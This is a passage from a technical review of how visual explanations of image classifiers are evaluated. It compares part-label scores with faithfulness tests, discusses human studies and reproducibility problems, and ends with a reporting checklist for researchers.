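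They therefore don't justify Wang and Vasconcelos's suggestion that ResNet-50 reasons in a more "human-like" way than VGG16. They based it on ResNet-50's higher label scores on birds, where the two models were about equally accurate. Those scores show only that ResNet-50's maps are closer to what people marked. To support a claim about reasoning, Wang and Vasconcelos would need to show that changing the marked parts affects ResNet-50's predictions more than VGG16's.

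#### Score a map that knows nothing

A team should run an edge detector and a centred blob through the same scoring program as the real methods. If either scores about as well, the benchmark doesn't measure anything specific to the network. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) left out ImageNet images in which the object's box covered more than half the picture, because a centred blob locates the object in about 52% of ImageNet images.

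For part labels, the blob should be on the bird, preferably on the head, where the points are close together. A blob at the centre of the picture is too easy to beat if it often lands on the body.

#### Delete what the map highlights

Deleting or inserting the highlighted pixels tests the network directly, but the score should be compared with that of a random pixel order. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925 for two heat-map methods on photographs of diseased crops, but adding the pixels in random order scored 0.902. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM's insertion score was lower, at 0.888, but random order scored only 0.605. If 1 is the maximum, the better crop map achieved 31% of the possible improvement over random order, compared with 72% for the sign-language map.

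Deletion also produces images unlike those the network was trained on. ROAR deals with this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from all the images and retraining the network. If accuracy stays high, the removed pixels supposedly weren't important. By this test, many popular interpretability methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that ROAR underestimates good methods. A heat map can give negative scores to features that fit the predicted class but fit another class better. In a map for "Herring Gull", a white head might get a negative score because it is even stronger evidence for another gull. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so the head stays in the picture. The retrained network can then use it to recognise many of the Herring Gulls, and the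 explanation is rated worse than it should be.

To address this, they keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and measure how well the network can still classify the images. They retrain only the final layer, so most of the original network stays the same. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds makes this about 100 times as fast as full retraining, and therefore practical for much larger comparisons.

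With part labels, a simpler test is to cover the highlighted part, then cover an equally large patch elsewhere on the bird instead, and compare how much the probability falls each time. If covering the bill lowers the probability by 0.30 and covering a random patch lowers it by 0.28, the bill has no special importance. Both covered images still differ from those the network was trained on, but by about the same amount.

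### How far the two kinds of score agree

If label scores and faithfulness scores ranked maps in the same order, the objection would matter less in practice. Nourelahi and colleagues tested this with nine explanation methods and 12 networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly. They used two scores based on hand-drawn boxes, the pointing game and box overlap, and compared them with insertion and deletion. The table gives the rank correlations:

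| Score | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| Box overlap | 0.08 | −0.09 |

Lower deletion scores are better, so the negative correlations also indicate slight agreement. But all four are close to zero, so how well a map fits the box barely helps predict its faithfulness score. The two box scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

Differences between the networks account for some of the disagreement. Seven of the 12 were trained on images altered to fool them, and the five trained only on such images were much less confident than the rest. If a network's probability starts at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the area under its deletion curve is usually smaller for any map. Average confidence and average deletion score had a correlation of 0.88 across the networks. Insertion and deletion therefore shouldn't be used to compare networks that differ in confidence,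 and the agreement within a single network may be higher than the table suggests.

The four scores agreed more about which methods were best on average, with Grad-CAM and RISE among the top three on all four. Averaging over thousands of maps can reveal a consistent difference between methods even if the scores rarely agree about a particular map.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also found partial agreement, in a smaller comparison on one network, ResNet-18. At the input layer, LRP and RISE did well on both localization and deletion, while Grad-CAM did badly on both. At the final layer, however, some methods did well on deletion despite poor localization. The localization score tests whether the map highlights the right image in a grid of images from different classes, so it needs only class labels.

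Akter and colleagues compared two ways of training a network instead of two explanation methods. They added a training objective that makes Grad-CAM maps stay consistent when the program flips or crops a scan. It used no tumour masks. The figures are averages over five splits of the patients:

| Score | Ordinary training | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the map inside the tumour (%) | 27.2 | 36.0 |
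| Share of heat inside the tumour (%) | 11.2 | 18.0 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both label scores improved clearly, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between splits. The study used only one dataset, one type of network and one explanation method, so it can't show how common this pattern is. It is still a good counterexample to the assumption that maps which fit the tumour better must be more faithful.

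When a label score and a faithfulness score disagree, the faithfulness score may be the one that is wrong. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that faithfulness scores often rank methods differently from one another. It describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperforms leading methods on several of these scores. *Sparks of Explainability* found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score all poorly predicted how much an explanation helps in practice.

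When the scores conflict for a photograph, an evaluator can cover the labelled part and the highlighted region separately, using patches of the same size. If covering the labelled part lowers the probability much more, the map probably missed something the network used. If covering the highlighted region lowers it much more, the map may be right and the label may be a poor guide to what this network uses. In the photograph of the gull, the second result would be enough to choose the map of the water over the outline of the bird.

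## Making results reproducible and comparable

A team that reports 70% consistency for its part-prototype network may be making three claims. At the least, it claims that rerunning its own program would give 70% again. It usually also expects that another team could get about 70% by following the published description. If it prints the figure next to another paper's 60%, it also claims that its network is more consistent than the other one.

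Fixed labels are nearly enough for a team to repeat its own score. The beak points in CUB-200-2011 don't change between runs, so the same trained network and program give the same result, apart from any random noise the program adds. Another team also needs a fixed procedure, because a different box size or rule for hidden parts can produce a different score from the same files. Comparing scores across papers requires all other conditions to match too, including the backbone and the cropping, because otherwise a ten-point gap may have nothing to do with the prototypes.

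### Experiments with people

In experiments with people, the judges also vary. Wang and Vasconcelos (NeurIPS 2019) tested deliberative explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a highlighted region and photographs of five classes, including the two named by the method, and had to pick the two classes the region could belong to. Workers agreed with the method on 51.9% of its regions, compared with 26.3% of random crops of the same size.

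Picking two of five classes at random would match the method 10% of the time. Workers shown random crops did better, possibly because the method's two classes tend to look alike, so workers can guess the pair from the photographs alone. The result therefore depends on the other three classes, and both percentages would probably fall if those were also similar gulls.

Workers agreed with one another on 59.4% of the method's regions and 33.7% of the random crops. If agreement with the method was counted only when workers agreed with one another, they chose the method's pair in 87% of those cases for its regions and 78% for random crops. Most of the method's advantage would then come from showing regions that people can agree on.

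The experiment measures whether people see the ambiguity, which labels can't capture. For example, attribute labels record that two gulls both have white bellies, but not whether a person looking at the belly would hesitate between them. Wang and Vasconcelos call the study preliminary. Another team would have trouble repeating it because the main text doesn't give the number of workers or explain how they chose the other three classes.

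The teaching experiment in *SCOUT* tests whether an explanation helps people learn. Wang and Vasconcelos first asked learners to classify 20 photographs of Hooded and Kentucky Warblers, and all of them answered "Don't know". The learners then studied ten pairs of photographs in which everything outside the highlighted regions was dark. When asked to name the species in 20 questions without highlighting, they averaged 95%, compared with 77% for learners who had studied whole images and 60% for those who had studied random regions.

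Whole images are a more useful comparison than random regions. Learners shown random regions often couldn't see the distinguishing parts and were told to ignore the dark areas, so they were likely to do poorly. The gain of 18 points over whole images suggests that the highlighting directed people to the right details. The reliability of that gain depends on the number of learners, which the main text doesn't give. One person who guesses has about a 25% chance of getting at least 12 of 20 questions (60%) right.

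The 95% also can't be compared with the earlier results of Goyal and colleagues, who designed the original experiment. Wang and Vasconcelos replaced the boxes with highlighted regions, changed the instructions and chose two species that people can't tell apart by colour alone. All three changes were reasonable, but any of them could affect how much people learn.

Even a perfect repetition would not test faithfulness. People could learn the same difference between the warblers from a field guide drawing, which has no connection to the network.

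Kim and colleagues introduced HIVE in 2022 as a method for having people evaluate visual explanations, including those of part-prototype networks. Tan and colleagues cite it and another 2022 experiment as evidence that methods such as Grad-CAM help people only slightly or not at all, which no label score could have revealed. But Huang and colleagues object that HIVE demands too much work from participants and gives subjective results.

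Even when two studies share a design, with the same questions and instructions, their participants will differ. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the participants' cultural background.

### Training a program to predict human ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2026), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues try to combine human judgement with a repeatable score. Their framework, PASTA, starts with about 633,000 ratings from 24 trained people. They rated explanations from 20 methods for 1,000 images from four datasets, with five people rating each explanation on each of six questions. A psychologist helped to design the protocol.

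They then trained a small network to predict the most common of the five ratings. For a heat map, a vision-language model such as CLIP turns the photograph, with the map laid over it, into a numerical summary that the network takes as input. For a concept-based explanation, the program turns the concepts into a sentence and summarises that instead. The predicted ratings put both kinds of explanation on one scale, which is hard to do with part labels.

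The table shows how well the program and a randomly chosen rater each agree with the most common rating. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large differences lower it more than small ones. The last column gives the best of four versions of the program.

| Question | One rater | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Is this how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.85 | 0.47 |
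| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Could most people understand it, whatever their background? | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| How much did it change after a light disturbance of the image? | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| How much did it change after a strong disturbance? | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The test was strict because neither its images nor its explanation methods had appeared in training. The comparison also favours the human rater, whose rating is one of the five used to find the most common answer. Even so, the program is a weak substitute for people on the last four questions. On the first two, the program could help compare averages over many explanations, but it isn't reliable enough to judge a single one.

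Once trained, the program gives the same score for the same explanation every time, so it largely solves the problem of repetition, but not that of validity. When Kazmierczak and colleagues steered RISE by scoring its masks with the PASTA score alone instead of the class probability, the predicted rating for one image rose from 4.13 to 4.32 out of 5, but measured faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The program also favours large highlighted areas. Anyone who optimises a method for this score should therefore report a separate test of faithfulness.

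Retraining the model can change the result. On the question about ease of understanding, the CLIP version had an average squared error of 2.11 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.53, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Teams that want comparable scores need to use the same trained model, not just the same training procedure.

### What can change while the labels stay the same

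Scores based on part labels avoid the problem of changing judges, but they still depend on many other choices. The table shows how much some of these choices matter on CUB-200-2011.

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ProtoPNet on ResNet34 or VGG19 | Consistency of 15.1% or 31.6% |
| How the program maps grid cells to pixels | One trained PixPNet on ResNet18 | Consistency of 25.2% or 59.2% |
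| Cropping to the bird | ST-ProtoPNet on DenseNet161, uncropped or cropped | Accuracy of 80.6% or 86.1% |
| Random seeds | One, three or five ProtoTree models on ResNet50 | Consistency of 16.4%, 17.2% or 16.8% |

The backbone and cropping figures come from separately trained networks. Carmichael and colleagues report both mapping scores for the same network, yet the scores differ by 34 points, more than the gap between most published methods.

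Random seeds, which determine a network's starting values and the order of its training images, seem to matter much less. Huang and colleagues combined models trained with different seeds, and the consistency score changed by less than one point. They also averaged their own network's scores over four seeds but didn't report the range, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of two or three points between networks is meaningful.

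Cropping could raise or lower consistency scores. If a bird fills half the width and half the height of a photograph, cropping to the bird and enlarging the result doubles the bird's width and height. The standard 72-pixel box then covers only a quarter as much of the bird, which makes it harder for a prototype to count as consistent. But cropping also removes distracting background, which may help. Results with and without cropping therefore belong in separate columns.

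The input size matters for the same reason. If a photograph is 448 pixels wide and high instead of 224, the box covers 2.6% of it instead of about 10%. A paper should therefore give the box's size as a share of the image as well as in pixels.

The noise level in the stability test also needs a unit. The standard deviation is 0.2, which is quite strong if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But programs often divide the values by roughly 0.22 first, and noise of 0.2 added after that step is equivalent to about 0.045 on the original scale. Two teams could both report "0.2" even though one used more than four times as much noise as the other.

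Merging left and right parts can change precision even when the highlighted region stays the same. Suppose a region contains the beak and both eyes, and only the eyes count as correct. The precision is 2/3 if each eye is a separate part and 1/2 if the evaluator merges them.

Teams may also score different photographs. In 2019, Wang and Vasconcelos used a trained network's difficulty scores to select the 100 hardest test images, so another team that trains its own network would probably select a somewhat different hundred. Publishing the file names would prevent this.

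### The same network in different papers

ProtoPNet's consistency score appears in at least three papers:

| Backbone | Huang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Carmichael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 15.1 | 15.1 | – |
| ResNet152 | 28.3 | 28.3 | – |
| VGG19 | 31.6 | 31.6 | – |
| DenseNet121 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 21.2 | 21.2 | – |

Carmichael and colleagues copied their figure from the earlier paper. Tan and colleagues almost certainly did the same, because their consistency, stability and accuracy figures for ProtoPNet match the earlier ones to the decimal on all five backbones. Training the networks again would have changed at least some of these 15 numbers. The agreement between the three papers therefore reflects one measurement of ProtoPNet, not a replication, and any mistake in that measurement affects all three comparisons.

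Copying results also hides variation. Carmichael and colleagues list only the version of each competing method with the highest reported accuracy. For ProtoPNet this is the DenseNet121 version, so a reader sees a consistency of 24.9% but not how much it varies with the backbone.

The network that Huang and colleagues proposed has different scores in the three papers, even though all of them list it with the DenseNet161 backbone:

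| Paper | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 72.0 | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| Carmichael and colleagues | 73.2 | 73.5 | 86.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | 56.3 | 61.5 | 84.7 |

The small differences in the second row may come from an earlier version of the paper by Huang and colleagues. The third row describes the simplified network that Tan and colleagues chose for their comparison. A table needs to state which version of each network it lists and whether each score was measured or copied.

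### Rankings that depend on the network and the images

Scores that need no part labels have similar problems. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, compares 11 heat-map methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. It ranks them on six scores, including insertion, deletion and how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. These are the average ranks of five methods on ImageNet, where 1 is best:

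| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 3.83 | 8.67 | 8.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| IG-IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients | 5.33 | 6.00 | 3.33 |
| Plain gradients | 9.50 | 8.33 | 7.67 |

Guided backpropagation is the best of the 11 methods on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT. The method changes how gradients pass back through ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. Vision transformers usually use a different operation, so the method has nothing to change and probably returns plain gradients. The identical insertion and deletion scores of guided backpropagation and plain gradients on both ViT and CLIP support this. Guided backpropagation was therefore hardly tested on transformers, and a reader who sees only the ranks would wrongly conclude that it explains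 them badly.

The average ranks count one result twice, because two of the six scores, PIC and AIC, are identical for every method. If they counted it once, Grad-CAM would fall from second place on ResNet-50 to a three-way tie for third. Publishing the separate scores, as this study does, lets readers find such problems.

The best method also depends on the images. With ResNet-50, nine of the ten medical datasets had a single winner, and seven different methods took first place. Grad-CAM never took first place and came last on one dataset. Some of this variation comes from poor classifiers. On two of the medical datasets, the network assigned practically every image to the same class, so there was little to explain. An evaluator should check the classifier's accuracy before ranking explanations of its predictions.

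For its larger datasets, the study used a random sample of 5,000 images. Grad-CAM's average insertion score on ResNet-50 was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the standard deviation measures variation between images, the average is uncertain by about 0.003. With 100 images, the uncertainty would be about 0.02, enough to reverse the order of two methods with similar scores.

### Shared code, replications and reviews

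Sharing code is the simplest way to specify a procedure exactly, because printed formulas can be incomplete. The consistency formula in Carmichael and colleagues' paper adds up a prototype's hits over all photographs of a species but doesn't divide by the number of photographs. A prototype that lands on the beak in only one of 30 photographs would score 1, above the threshold of 0.8, and count as consistent. The surrounding text describes a frequency, so the actual program presumably divides. A team working only from the formula could find that nearly every prototype passes.

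Publishing detailed results also helps. Huang and colleagues give an example of an inconsistent prototype whose highest share for any part is 0.13 in the text but 0.33 in the figure caption. The prototype is inconsistent at either value, but a file with the shares for every prototype would show which is correct.

Shared code can also spread mistakes. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's original code uses test accuracy to guide training, and that the released code for its extensions has no separate validation set either. A second team that runs this code may reproduce the published accuracy, but that figure will still be too high.

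Replications are most useful when researchers examine the procedure as well as rerun it, as Opłatek and colleagues did for FunnyBirds and Choe and colleagues did for localization. In both cases, the labels had not changed, and the errors were in how people used them.

Evaluation libraries such as Quantus, OpenXAI and Xplique implement common metrics, so fewer teams have to write their own. Dembinsky and colleagues list 27 metrics for Quantus, in categories that include faithfulness, robustness and localization. They also describe a 2023 review that found 86 metrics in 17 such toolkits. With so many toolkits, a paper has to give the name, version and settings of the library it used. For scores based on bird parts, the evaluator also has to publish the list of correct parts, because a general library can't supply it.

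The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, published in January 2026, addresses the confusion over names. It sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups by what they compute, then classifies the groups by the type of explanation, the information a metric needs and the quality it is meant to measure. Earlier reviews each listed between 10 and 90 metrics, often for only one type of explanation or one field. The grouping makes it easier to check whether a proposed metric already exists under another name.

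Grouping metrics can't make their scores comparable, because two metrics in the same group can still use different thresholds, boxes or images. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks standard evaluation protocols and agreement on which metrics to use.

### A reporting checklist

A page of details and a few extra files would prevent most of the failures described here. The items below apply to any explanation score based on part, attribute or segmentation labels, except the last, which applies to experiments with people.

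| Report | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, label corrections and train–test split | Two teams score different photographs, or give a bird the wrong species |
| File names of the scored images and the rule for choosing them | Each team selects its own "hardest 100" |
| Cropping and input size | A fixed box covers a different share of the bird |
| Merged parts and the rule for hidden parts | The same region or prototype gets a different score |
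| The final list of correct parts, with all cut-offs, smoothing and randomly drawn classes | Two teams derive different right answers from the same labels |
| Scores for several region sizes, box sizes or thresholds | A method wins only because one setting suits it |
| The exact trained weights, and results on at least two backbones | Readers mistake an effect of the backbone for an effect of the method |
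| The mapping from grid cells to pixels, with a test that uses no part labels | A good prototype fails because its box is in the wrong place |
| Every label and image used for training or tuning | The test set influences the method it is supposed to test |
| The classifier's accuracy, and whether the score includes wrong predictions | The score describes explanations of a classifier that doesn't work |
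| Scores for a random region on the object and for a map with no access to the network | A result near chance looks impressive |
| Number of seeds, range of results and uncertainty over images | Luck looks like progress |
| Whether each competing score was measured or copied, and for which version | One measurement looks like independent confirmation, or a weakened competitor looks like the real one |
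| Code, library versions, noise units and results for each image or prototype | Nobody can find a mistake in the formula or program |
| A test that changes or covers the highlighted part | A map matches the labels but not what the network uses |
| For experiments with people: number of participants, recruitment, instructions, images, answer options and control condition | Nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the people or the design |
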